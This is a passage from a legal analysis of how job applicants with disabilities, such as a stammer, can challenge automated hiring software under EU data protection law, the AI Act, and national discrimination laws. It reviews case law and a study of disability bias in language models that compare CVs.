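The applicant with the stammer can use that last suggestion by asking what the score would have been if they had spoken the same words without the blocks and repetitions. If that score would have passed, the applicant has good evidence of a disadvantage that other people who stammer are likely to share. If the reply lists repeated syllables among the features that lowered the score, the applicant also has evidence of direct discrimination, which the example has lacked so far. A reply of "communication: 3 out of 10" would not meet the judgment's requirements, because it explains almost nothing.

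The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. A company that relies on secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An applicant can also start with a complaint to the authority, which costs less than a lawsuit.

Article 22 also bans solely automated decisions in principle, subject to exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. In the running example, the applicant had nowhere to ask for another format. They can now write: "I stammer; please have someone assess my answers, or let me answer in writing." Once the company receives this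 message, it knows about the disability and has a request for accommodation. If it refuses while the job is still open, the dispute becomes an ordinary one about an employer's refusal of a request.

Some of these rights may become narrower. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies reject access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers would surely cite such a rule against applicants preparing discrimination claims. The proposal is part of a wider legislative package, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the German IT security company usd, puts agreement on the package's remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

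### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act places its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, including software intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people, as a scored interview does. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

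These rules were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers needed and the national authorities were both late. A week before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not change the Act's general starting date, so in December 2026 other parts of the Act apply but these rules do not yet.

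| Rule in the AI Act | What an applicant could learn from it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work from voice or other biometric data (Article 5) | Whether the interview scored something the employer may not score | 2 February 2025 |
| People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | That software, not a recruiter, was asking the questions | 2 August 2026 |
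| Equality bodies' access to documents (Article 77) | What the supplier recorded about the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | What part the software played and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but open to dispute |
| Notice to people affected (Article 26) | That software made or supported the decision | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Whether anyone could have overruled the score | 2 December 2027 |
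| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 26) | When the system ran and what it recorded | 2 December 2027 |

The ban on inferring emotions is the oldest of these rules and is easy to overlook. The Commission's guidelines apply it to recruitment as well as to existing staff. A company that uses software advertised as detecting "enthusiasm" in a voice may therefore be breaching the ban, even if it complies with disability law.

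The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk, sets out the duties employers will have as "deployers", the organisations that use a system. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, and a recital adds that this notice should mention the right to an explanation. They will also have to assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which will help only applicants who act quickly. The article does not entitle applicants to see those logs, so they would still need to use the GDPR or a court order to get them.

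Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR, takes this to include recruitment software. A works council would then know which system the company uses, and might tell a rejected applicant who asked.

### Does the right to an explanation exist yet?

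Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision if the deployer based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision affects them significantly, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Wendehorst and Dorffner think the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR, covering any use of a system that is liable to influence the outcome substantially. A recruiter who weighs a system's score alongside other factors would then owe an explanation under the AI Act but perhaps not under the GDPR. They also argue that an employer cannot avoid the duty by claiming to have used a high-risk system only in a minor way. Wendehorst is not a neutral reader, since Wendehorst's earlier proposals for the ministry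 led at least indirectly to the article, but the reasoning is sound, because the legislature would have had no reason to adopt Article 86 if it added nothing. According to a more sceptical paper from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, the right is likely to have limited practical effect alongside its GDPR equivalent. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, so the GDPR comes first for a fully automated rejection.

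It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk does not apply to hiring software until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers the software because Annex III lists it.

The company has a better argument in Article 111, as the Digital Omnibus amended it. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act binds operators, including deployers, "only if" the design changes significantly on or after that date. Interview software in use today will have been on the market before the rules start to apply in December 2027. On this reading, the company does not have to give an explanation under the Act now, and will not have to later unless the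 supplier significantly changes the design. Public employers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, but private employers have no such deadline.

On a literal reading, an older recruitment chatbot would also escape the duty to reveal that it is a machine, which the legislature can hardly have intended. The recital explaining the change refers to giving providers time and sparing them new certification, not to withholding explanations from the people they score. Even so, the company's reading is closer to the text, and an applicant who has a GDPR claim should not base the case on Article 86.

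### Equality bodies

A public equality body may be able to obtain information that a single applicant cannot. The Directive did not require Member States to have such a body for disability, but Directive 2024/1499 now does. Its companion, Directive 2024/1500, sets the same standards for sex equality at work. Under both, equality bodies must be able to investigate a possible breach, after a complaint or on their own initiative, and must have effective rights of access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination occurred. They must also be able to take part in court proceedings. The recitals call for equality bodies to have the staff and technical means to assess automated systems.

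Member States had until 19 June 2026 to put both directives into national law, and the powers their equality bodies already had varied widely. France's Defender of Rights could already demand documents from a private employer and go to a judge if the employer refused. Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency could only ask the parties for a statement, with the complainant's consent. Where a state is late, its equality body cannot normally use a directive to compel a private company, so an applicant has to look at what the national statute currently allows.

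The AI Act gives equality bodies a second source of information. Under Article 77 as amended, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, for documentation it needs for its work, and the authority must get it from the supplier or employer if necessary. If the documents do not settle whether there was discrimination, the body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. An expert could then test the system with matched recordings, which an applicant cannot do alone. For now the power is of limited use, because suppliers of hiring software do not have to draw up the Act's technical documentation until December 2027, and older systems may be exempt even then.

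### Can a breach of these duties move the burden of proof?

If the company ignores the access request, the applicant could argue that this alone should make a court presume discrimination. *Meister* offers some support, because the Court let a national judge take account of an employer's refusal to give information it had no duty to give. A refusal to give information the law requires should weigh at least as much.

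The Court of Justice has never held that a breach of the GDPR or the AI Act is enough by itself to establish prima facie discrimination, and there are good reasons to think it would not. A company that ignores every access request treats applicants with and without disabilities alike. The EU legislature has also written such a rule explicitly for pay discrimination. Under Article 18 of the Pay Transparency Directive (2023), an employer that has not met its pay transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate on pay, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains a similar rule. Ms Meister lost when her case went back to Germany's Federal Labour Court.

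That court has accepted that breaching a different kind of duty can raise a presumption of discrimination. German law requires public employers, for example, to invite severely disabled applicants to interview unless they are plainly unsuitable, and the court has held that failing to do so normally raises a presumption of disability discrimination. Because the duty exists for disabled people, breaching it suggests something about how the employer regards them. That inference is much weaker when an employer breaches a duty to explain an algorithm, because such duties protect everybody.

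The breach carries more weight when the missing information would show whether the stammer affected the score. If a company sends the privacy notice and the score but withholds the transcript, a judge can ask why and consider the omission alongside the ninety-second limit and the therapist's report.

If the company made a fully automated decision and offered no way to reach a person, it breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Apart from what the breach may show about motive, the lack of a contact shows that an applicant who needed a different format had no one to ask. This helps the applicant on both the separate-form view and the two-forms view.

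## How national laws and tribunals have treated refusals, tests and algorithms

Applicants sue under national law, and several Member States have their own rules on the point where the separate-form and two-forms views disagree. The applicant with the stammer could therefore have a strong claim in Spain and a doubtful one in Germany on the same facts. The Directive allows this difference because it sets only minimum requirements.

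### Where the statute calls a refusal discrimination

Spain has the most explicit rule. Its Law 15/2022 on equal treatment (BOE, 2022) classes the denial of reasonable accommodation to a disabled person as *direct* discrimination. The label fits awkwardly, since a company that never thought about people who stammer has not singled them out. But under this rule, applicants do not have to compare themselves with other candidates, and Spanish judges do not have to read the CRPD's definition of discrimination into the Directive.

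Under Article 30 of the law, the claimant must present "well-founded indications" of discrimination. The employer must then give an objective and reasonable justification, backed by sufficient proof, for its conduct and the proportionality of that conduct. Because Article 30 expressly makes the employer justify proportionality, an employer would have a weak argument if it claimed that the claimant must show the change was proportionate because the law's definition of reasonable accommodation already excludes disproportionate changes.

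The Spanish law also covers some applicants whom the Directive might not. It defines indirect discrimination as a particular disadvantage to "one or several persons", so an applicant with a rare combination of impairments does not need to show that a group shares the disadvantage. The Council dropped similar wording from the Directive. The Spanish law also bans discrimination because of illness or a health condition, which helps applicants who cannot prove that an impairment is long-term, although only disabled people can claim accommodation.

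Article 9 covers selection criteria and forbids employers to ask applicants about their health. The company in the running example might argue that it did not know about the stammer because it was not allowed to ask. But it could have asked, "Do you need this interview in another format?" That question is about the interview, and the applicant can answer it without naming a condition.

The article on artificial intelligence is much weaker. Public administrations are to favour mechanisms that reduce bias in the algorithms they use, where technically feasible, and companies are to "promote" ethical AI. A rejected applicant would find either duty hard to enforce, so a Spanish claim about hiring software would rest on the ordinary rules about accommodation and selection.

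Article 14 of Belgium's Act of 10 May 2007 treats a refusal to accommodate as a form of discrimination in its own right, alongside direct and indirect discrimination. The Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi tendant à lutter contre certaines formes de discrimination* (2007), the committee text of the bill that became the Act, defines accommodation almost exactly as the Directive does. It sets out its scope in more detail, however, and covers both the selection criteria and the "selection channels" used in recruitment, a term that plainly covers a compulsory recorded interview.

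Article 28 of the Act shifts the burden of proof for discrimination generally, including refusals to accommodate. It also gives examples of facts that can raise a presumption. For direct discrimination, these include a pattern of unfavourable treatment, which separate reports to the equality body can reveal. If three rejected applicants who stammer each complained to that body, their reports might therefore support one another's claims. For indirect discrimination, a claimant may rely on general statistics or on facts of common knowledge. A judge could perhaps accept as common knowledge that a stammer takes up time in a ninety-second answer.

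A Belgian claimant can also choose a fixed sum instead of proving loss. In employment cases this sum is normally six months' gross pay, or three months' pay if the employer shows that it would have treated the claimant the same way without discriminating.

The Netherlands reaches the same result through different drafting. Its 2003 act on equal treatment on grounds of disability or chronic illness bans "distinction", and Article 2 extends the ban to include a duty to make effective adjustments according to need, unless they would be a disproportionate burden. Anyone who breaches the duty therefore makes a prohibited distinction. Article 10 shifts the burden of proof once the claimant puts forward facts that suggest such a distinction, so it covers refusals without a special provision.

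The phrase "according to need" is the main difficulty for a Dutch applicant, who normally has to make the need known. The company would rely on that, and the applicant would answer, as elsewhere, that the company had provided nobody to tell. The applicant can take the dispute to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for free and without a lawyer, but its opinions do not bind the parties.

### France: an implicit refusal can be enough

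French law falls between these statutes and the two-forms view. Under Article L. 5213-6 of the Labour Code, refusing to take appropriate measures for a disabled worker "can" constitute discrimination. The legislature did not specify when a refusal is discriminatory, so the courts had to decide.

In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.652* (2024), the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for labour disputes, set out a two-step test. The judge first asks whether the claimant has presented facts that suggest disability discrimination. The court's leading example is an employer's refusal, "even implicit", to take concrete and appropriate accommodation measures that the employee requested or that the occupational doctor or staff committee recommended. Another is refusing an employee's request to bring in an agency that supports disabled workers. The judge then asks whether the employer has shown that the measures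 were materially impossible or that the burden was disproportionate.

Under the French test, the refusal therefore raises a presumption of discrimination and, unless the employer justifies it, is itself discrimination. The claimant does not have to identify a neutral rule or show what happened to other people. The court cited the CRPD's definition of discrimination and Articles 2 and 5 of the Directive as the basis for the test, so those who see failure to accommodate as a separate form of discrimination can fairly rely on its reasoning outside France.

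The claimant in that case nevertheless lost, at least for the time being. She was a cleaner who had been on sick leave for almost five years after an accident at work. The occupational doctor found her unfit for cleaning but able to do part-time work from home that did not strain her right arm. Her employer, which had more than 5,000 staff, dismissed her. The Paris Court of Appeal declared the dismissal void because the company had ignored her status as a disabled worker and offered her no particular measure. The company objected that this was an omission, not a refusal. The Cour de cassation set aside that part of the judgment, including €20,000 in damages, and sent the case back because the lower court had not applied the two steps.

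The court did not hold that an omission can never be a refusal, and its phrase "even implicit" suggests that some omissions are, so this outcome may not help a company that forgot about disabled applicants. The lower court erred by inferring discrimination directly from the employer's breach without asking whether the employer could justify it.

A shorter judgment a year later shows how little the first step can require. In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 24-11.728* (2025), the claimant was a customer adviser on a six-month contract. The occupational doctor recommended an ergonomic chair with a lumbar support, armrests and a footrest. The company never bought her one because her contract would soon end, but it submitted an invoice showing that it bought a similar chair for another employee four months after she left. The Douai Court of Appeal found only a breach of contract because she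 had presented no other facts suggesting discrimination. The Cour de cassation disagreed, holding that the doctor's recommendation and the company's failure to buy the chair were enough to suggest a refusal, which the company had to justify.

In France, refusing a requested accommodation is discrimination, but merely failing to find a disabled employee another post is not discrimination in itself, according to slides from the Paris bar association (Barreau de Paris, 2025). This limit matters less to job applicants than to staff.

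The applicant with the stammer could also fail altogether because the version of Article L. 5213-6 that the court applied protects only listed categories of workers, chiefly those whom an official commission has recognised as disabled. An applicant without that recognition would have to argue that the Directive requires a wider reading, using the Court of Justice's definition of disability. Both judgments also concern staff, who have an occupational doctor to write a recommendation. Job applicants have no such doctor, so they would have to make the request themselves or persuade the judge that a compulsory format with no alternative is an implicit refusal. They can make that argument in principle, because the French rule on proof expressly covers job applicants.

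### Ireland and Germany: a duty outside the definition

Section 16(3) of Ireland's Employment Equality Acts requires employers to take appropriate measures for disabled people, including applicants, but the Acts do not list a refusal to do so as a form of discrimination. Under the Equal Status Acts, which cover goods and services, discrimination "includes" a service provider's failure to do all that is reasonable to accommodate a disabled customer. An employer could argue that the legislature chose not to make refusal a form of discrimination in employment, since it did so for services.

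In practice, Irish tribunals hear failure to accommodate as a complaint under the Acts without much debate about how to classify it. Section 85A divides the burden of proof in the same way as Article 10 of the Directive. The leading judgment is *Nano Nagle School v Daly* (2019), about a special needs assistant who used a wheelchair after a road accident and could do only some of her duties. The Irish Supreme Court held that the school had to consider redistributing tasks, but that failing to consult her was not in itself a breach. An Irish applicant therefore gains little by proving only that the company never thought about disability, and must also show what it should have done.

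German law is closest to the two-forms view. The General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 (AGG) defines direct and indirect discrimination, harassment, sexual harassment and instructions to discriminate, but not refusal of accommodation. Severely disabled employees have a right to an adapted workplace under a separate social code. Since 2016 a federal act on equality for disabled people has classed refusal of accommodation as discrimination, but it was written for public authorities, not private employers.

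The Federal Labour Court has brought accommodation into the discrimination claim anyway. In 2013 it decided the case of a laboratory assistant whom a cancer-drug maker had dismissed from clean-room work because he had HIV. The court held that he was disabled, and that the dismissal was void if the company could have made his work possible by reasonable accommodation. It sent the case back to determine whether the company could have done so. On this reasoning, the dismissal is the unlawful act, and the employer's ability to defend it depends on whether reasonable accommodation was possible, much as the two-forms view proposes.

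Under section 22 of the AGG, the claimant must prove indications from which a court may presume a disadvantage *because of* disability, and the employer must then prove that there was no breach. For the applicant with the stammer, the causal link is hard to establish. A missing contact address suggests carelessness, and a German court might find that it does not indicate a disadvantage because of disability. A claim of indirect discrimination based on the time limit avoids this problem.

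| Member State | Status of a refusal in employment | What the applicant must establish | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Direct discrimination | Well-founded indications of a refusal | An objective, reasonable and proportionate justification |
| Belgium | A separate form of discrimination | Facts from which a court may presume a refusal | That there was no discrimination, for instance because the burden was disproportionate |
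| Netherlands | Part of the ban on distinction | Facts suggesting a refusal, normally including a need the employer knew about | That it did not breach the Act |
| France | "Can" be discrimination | Facts suggesting a refusal, even an implicit one | That the measure was impossible or disproportionate |
| Ireland | Breach of a duty the statute does not list as discrimination | A disability and facts from which a tribunal may presume discrimination | The contrary |
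| Germany | Relevant inside direct or indirect discrimination | Indications linking the disadvantage to disability | That there was no breach |

The statutes matter most when an applicant can easily prove the company's failure to accommodate but not its effect on other people. In the first four states, a therapist's report, the interview rules and an unanswered email asking for written questions would do much to establish a prima facie case. In Germany, an applicant with the same documents would also have to argue that a rule disadvantages a group.

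### Germany: the application nobody read

In Germany, applicants have a stronger position when a public employer had a duty to invite them to an interview, because failing to invite them normally raises a presumption of disability discrimination. The duty covers people officially recognised as severely disabled and those with a status treated as equivalent.

The facts of a January 2020 judgment (8 AZR 484/18) are close to those of automated hiring. A man with the equal status applied by email to train as a bailiff in North Rhine-Westphalia and mentioned the status in his application. He was not invited to an interview. The state explained that the Outlook mailbox filled up quickly, that the staff who used it had not clearly agreed who did what, and that the application never reached the people who handled the selection. It argued that it had not rejected him because of his disability, since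 no decision-maker knew he had applied.

The court held that the state had to invite the applicant because his email had arrived, and that the missing invitation raised a presumption of discrimination. The state had not shown that exceptional circumstances had prevented it from taking notice of the application, and its own disorganisation did not rebut the presumption. The applicant received €3,717.30.

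The same reasoning should apply to screening software. If a public employer's tool discards an application that mentioned the status before a person opens it, the employer is in much the same position as the one whose mailbox was full, because the filtering is part of how it organises its recruitment. The employer may lose on that ground even if the tool never processed the word "disabled".

The rule does not apply in the running example because the company is private. Many people who stammer would also not reach the official threshold. The applicant must also have disclosed the status clearly, in the covering letter or prominently in the CV, and a standard online form may have no obvious place for this. Private employers do have related duties towards severely disabled people, such as checking with the employment agency whether one could fill a vacancy. In 2011 the Federal Labour Court treated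 a failure to make this check as an indication of discrimination too.

### *Brookes*: a multiple-choice test marked by computer

In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), a government employer defended an online test before the Employment Appeal Tribunal while the United Kingdom was still bound by the Directive. The Equality Act 2010 applied, under which failing to comply with the duty to make reasonable adjustments, the British term for accommodation, is discrimination.

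Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied in 2015 to become a trainee solicitor in the Government Legal Service, which received several thousand applications a year for about 35 places. The first stage was a situational judgment test, in which candidates read short work scenarios and chose among fixed answers that a computer could mark without human judgment. Before applications opened, Ms Brookes asked to give short written answers instead. The recruitment team replied that no other format was available. It offered her extra time, although the test had no time limit, and a guaranteed interview if she passed this test and two others. She took the test unchanged and scored 12 out of 22, below the pass mark of 14 that was set afterwards.

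She represented herself, and the employment tribunal found indirect discrimination, a failure to make reasonable adjustments, and unfavourable treatment because of something arising from her disability. The last is a British category with no direct counterpart in the Directive. The Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed the employer's appeal.

The employer accepted that she was disabled, that it knew this, and that it required everyone to take and pass the test. The parties disputed whether the format had put her at a disadvantage, and nobody could prove directly why she had chosen the wrong options. A psychiatrist who had treated her since university said that some autistic people do well in such tests because they think logically. The employer's psychiatrist had never met her and could not comment on her case, but he said the test would have placed people with Asperger's at a disadvantage.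 The tribunal called the medical evidence inconclusive.

The tribunal still found for her by combining facts that would each have been weak alone. She fitted the profile both experts described, which included difficulty imagining hypothetical situations. She was capable and committed, and her work as a paralegal had given her practice in making decisions. Her university had adjusted her exams, and the same psychiatrist had advised at the time against ambiguous questions. Of the few candidates who had declared autism or Asperger's, only one had passed. The employer offered no other explanation for her score.

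The employer objected that the tribunal had drawn a conclusion about an individual from evidence about a group, and had relied on a tiny sample. It also pointed out that no other autistic candidate had asked for a different format. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found the tribunal's reasoning impeccable. It observed that the same disability may affect people differently, so the lack of other requests proved little. It also thought the tribunal had gone further than necessary, since Ms Brookes had to prove only that the format made passing substantially more difficult, not that she failed because of Asperger's.

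That last point helps the applicant with the stammer. The company will say that the answers may have been poor. On the reasoning in *Brookes*, the applicant can reply that the question is whether the ninety-second limit made it substantially harder to pass. A therapist can give evidence on that without knowing anything about the scoring model.

The employer also defended the test as a way to measure the ability to make effective decisions, which the tribunal accepted as a legitimate aim. The employer argued that changing the format would stop the test measuring that ability, but neither expert supported this and the tribunal rejected it. Other evidence concerned cost, logistics and the subjectivity of marking written answers. The tribunal accepted that running two formats side by side would not be ideal, but thought the disadvantage to her outweighed these difficulties. It noted that the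 employer had refused "on principle rather than on practical grounds".

The tribunal awarded £860 and recommended a written apology and a review of the recruitment procedures with a view to more flexible testing. A company that screens thousands of people might treat awards this small as a routine expense, and the recommended review was probably worth more to later applicants than the money was to Ms Brookes.

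*Brookes* is the nearest reported case to a software-scored interview, but its facts favoured the applicant more than those of the running example do. Ms Brookes had asked for a specific change before the test and been refused in writing, and the employer admitted that it knew of her disability. Under the Equality Act, an employer does not owe an applicant an adjustment if it neither knows nor could reasonably be expected to know of the disability and the likely disadvantage. The Directive has no such clause, so an applicant elsewhere in Europe may have more room to argue that one was owed. The test was also simple enough for the judges to understand without anyone explaining a machine-learning model, and nobody disputed what the computer measured.

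### *Latif*: how precisely the applicant must describe the change

Ten years earlier, the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered what shifts the burden of proof in an accommodation claim in *Project Management Institute v Latif* (2007). The respondent was an American body that awards professional qualifications, not an employer, but the duty and the rule on proof were much the same.

Ms Latif, who is blind, registered for the institute's computer-based examination in 2005. She asked to use her own laptop, or to have her screen-reading software installed on the test centre's computer, with a reader to explain diagrams. The institute gave her a human reader and double time but refused both computer options. She passed at the first attempt, but sued and won because the arrangements had disadvantaged her regardless of her mark. An applicant who passes a badly designed interview can therefore still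 have a claim, at least under the British statute.

The tribunal accepted the institute's objections, based on security risks and possible cheating, to both of her original requests. During the hearing, her barrister proposed the new adjustment that won the case, a stand-alone computer at the test centre loaded with her software and with the questions as a Word document. The tribunal estimated that this would cost no more than a few hundred pounds. It thought that a similar solution would have emerged if the institute had listened to her instead of treating blind candidates as a single class.

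On appeal, her barrister argued that once she had shown a disadvantage, the institute had to prove that no further step was reasonable. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this because the institute would have had to think of every possible change and rule it out. It set the order of proof as follows.

1. The claimant proves that an arrangement exists and that it puts them at a substantial disadvantage. The tribunal doubted that the burden ever moves on these points, since they are questions of fact that the claimant can address.
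2. The claimant points to some adjustment that appears reasonable on its face and would reduce the disadvantage.
3. The respondent must then prove that making it would not have been reasonable in its particular circumstances.

The claimant does not need a detailed plan, as long as the respondent understands the broad nature of the change and can say whether it could be done. The claimant need not have suggested the change at the time. In exceptional cases it may emerge only at the hearing, provided that the respondent gets a fair chance to answer. The tribunal may also raise an obvious adjustment itself, particularly for someone without a lawyer. According to Employment Cases Update's *Jennings v Barts & The London NHS Trust*, a later appeal confirmed that, at the second step, *Latif* requires claimants only to identify the adjustments they say were reasonable.

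The judgment is less favourable to claimants on the question of assessment. The appeal tribunal held that failing to assess a person's needs is not in itself a breach, although the tribunal below had found a breach partly because the institute never assessed Ms Latif's needs. A respondent that provides the right adjustment has done its duty, even if it did so by luck. But it cannot use its failure to assess as a defence if a proper assessment would have revealed the adjustment. The Irish Supreme Court took a similar position on consultation in *Nano Nagle*.

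In the running example, "written answers to the same five questions" satisfies the second step. The company would have to explain why that was unreasonable, and it could not object that the applicant had not suggested it earlier. Under the British statute, it could still argue that it did not know about the stammer. *Latif* removes only the need for a timely suggestion, which is easy to confuse with the need for knowledge because the same email usually discloses the disability and suggests the adjustment.

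*Latif* is at most persuasive authority for courts applying the Directive, but it solves a problem with Article 10, which was not drafted with refusals to accommodate in mind. A court that extends the shift in the burden of proof to these refusals needs to say which facts trigger it, and an identified, apparently reasonable change is a sensible threshold. The applicant then has to show what they need, which they know, and the employer has to show what only it knows, such as the cost and the supplier's settings.

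### An Irish applicant who asked and still lost

In 2025, Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment complaints at first instance, found that a claimant who had made a written request had not established even a prima facie case (ADJ-00057446). This account follows *A Job Applicant v A Human Rights Organisation* (Barrett, 2025), an Irish barrister's summary of the decision.

The complainant applied for a senior post and asked in writing for the interview questions in advance and for extra time. A recruitment consultant then held a pre-screening interview without providing either. The complainant said the consultant asked intrusive questions about her post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), her care arrangements and her country of origin. She did not make the shortlist. The organisation replied that her request referred only to the formal interview, that pre-screening was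 a conversation to clarify CVs, and that it had shortlisted on qualifications and experience. The consultant denied asking inappropriate questions.

The adjudicating officer dismissed the complaint. The complainant had produced no medical evidence that her PTSD was a disability under the Acts, and an adjudicator could not speculate about whether it was. She had also named no comparator, meaning a person the organisation had treated better. For the race claim, the officer considered her reading of a facial expression insufficient.

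The first reason is a practical warning, because a letter from the psychiatrist who had known Ms Brookes for years would probably have avoided the problem.

The second reason is harder to defend if it also disposed of the request for accommodation. A comparator makes sense where someone alleges less favourable treatment, but little sense where the complaint is that one person needed a different interview from the one everyone got. Barrett does not report a separate ruling on the accommodation request, so the decision is not authority that such a claim needs a comparator. It does suggest that an accommodation claim may fail for lack of a comparator if the tribunal treats it only as a claim of less favourable treatment. A complainant in Ireland would therefore be wise to plead section 16(3) separately and ask for a ruling on it.

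The argument about stages is likely to recur in automated hiring. A company may apply its adjustment request form only to the final interview, after software has scored a CV, a game and a recording. An applicant who fills in the form on the first day may find that nobody passed it to the supplier. Barrett advises employers to acknowledge an early or unclear request and deal with it in good faith. Applicants are safest if they state that the request covers every stage, including any automated one.

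### Deliveroo: a score that ignored the reason for an absence

The best-known European judgment on a discriminatory algorithm in working life is the Bologna labour court's ruling against the food delivery company Deliveroo on 31 December 2020, in a case brought by three trade union federations. The case concerned access to work, though not recruitment. Deliveroo gave each rider a score that decided how early they could book delivery slots for the following week. Riders with the best scores could book on Monday morning, while the others had to wait until the afternoon, when fewer good slots remained.

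The score depended on "reliability" and "participation". A rider's reliability fell if they booked a slot and neither logged in nor cancelled at least 24 hours ahead. Participation measured availability during the busiest hours, on weekend evenings. The system did not record why a rider had stayed away, so riders who were on strike or ill lost the same points as riders who had forgotten the shift.

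The court found indirect discrimination. The cancellation rule was neutral in form but disadvantaged riders who exercised a right to stop work, in particular the right to strike. The company had treated different reasons for cancelling as if they were the same. The judge considered it significant that Deliveroo made exceptions in two situations, an accident on consecutive shifts and a fault in the platform. The company could therefore take account of reasons when it wanted to, and had chosen the software's "blindness" to other reasons.

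The lack of evidence about the algorithm also counted against Deliveroo, which held the information. The unions could describe the booking system from the riders' side but could not inspect the algorithm. Deliveroo did not explain or prove how it actually calculated its statistics, and the court observed that this prevented a closer examination. The unions also had standing to sue without naming an individual victim, because the practice affected riders who could not readily be identified. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling, although the company said it had already stopped using the system.

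A lawyer for a disabled applicant can take two arguments from this. First, a system that cannot register a reason for a poor result may discriminate because of that limitation, which matches what the Court of Justice held about absences in *HK Danmark* and *Nobel Plastiques*. CV-screening software that marks down a two-year gap without checking whether illness caused it has the same limitation. Second, an employer that already adjusts scores, for example by letting candidates re-record after a technical failure, will struggle to argue that it cannot adjust them for a stammer.

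The judgment is a limited precedent. It is a first-instance decision by one Italian court, and the ground was personal beliefs, which the court took to cover trade union activity. The court mentioned illness only as another example of a reason the system ignored. It did not consider accommodation, since the remedy it had in mind was changing the rule for everyone.

### A Dutch case on proof against software

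In a dispute before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about race and a university exam, the burden of proof shifted to the respondent, which then discharged it. A disabled applicant's complaint would follow the same steps.

A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam took remote exams during the pandemic with Proctorio, software that uses the student's webcam to detect cheating. She reported that it repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to sit with a lamp shining on it. In an interim opinion of December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that she had presented enough facts for a presumption of indirect discrimination. She did not know how the software worked, but she relied on her own experience of the failures and on academic research showing that face detection generally performs worse on darker skin. The university then had ten weeks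 to prove that the software had not discriminated against her.

It succeeded. In October 2023, after the university had analysed data from the exams, the institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged this student because of her skin colour, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

The first half of the case is encouraging for applicants, because published research on a type of software, combined with one person's documented trouble, shifted the burden of proof without any access to the particular product. The student still lost, because the university could answer a general finding about face detection with logs of that student's own sessions. A company with a recording, a transcript and a breakdown of scores could try the same, though a garbled transcript would harm its defence. An applicant who wants to follow the Dutch student's route needs research of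 comparable quality on how speech software performs for people who stammer.

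## What studies show about disabled applicants and automated assessment

A disabled job applicant who wants to rely on published research, as the Dutch student did, can find studies of the language models that compare CVs and the software that transcribes speech. Studies of complete hiring products are much rarer, because outsiders seldom get access and most employers do not record who is disabled. The experiments mostly use American data or English speech, and their results go out of date quickly because suppliers change the models inside their products.

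### Language models that choose between CVs

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 language models make about two million hiring choices. They built CVs for 177 US occupations from public labour-market data. Each CV included a short block stating the candidate's gender and race, and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The versions of each CV differed only in this block, so the researchers could separate the weight a model gave to disability from the weight it gave to education or experience.

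Twenty of the models had gone through alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. On average, these models chose a disabled candidate 6% less often than an otherwise identical candidate without a disability. They favoured women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%.

The 6% refers to odds. Choosing between two equally good candidates, the average model would pick the disabled one about 48 times in 100 instead of 50. A penalty that small would rarely decide a particular application, but over 10,000 such pairs, about 170 disabled candidates would lose a place that a neutral model would have given them.

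Wang and colleagues compare their result with a review of 169 experiments on hiring discrimination, in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive replies. The two figures measure different things, since the employers could reply to everyone or no one, while the models had to choose. An employer's argument that human recruiters do worse would also be a poor defence, because the Directive compares a disabled applicant with a non-disabled one, not software with the recruiters it replaced.

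The average also combines aligned models that favoured the disabled candidate with others that favoured the non-disabled candidate, whereas nearly all of them favoured women and Black candidates. A supplier can therefore answer this study by showing that its own model does not penalise disabled candidates, and a claimant needs to know which model the supplier uses.

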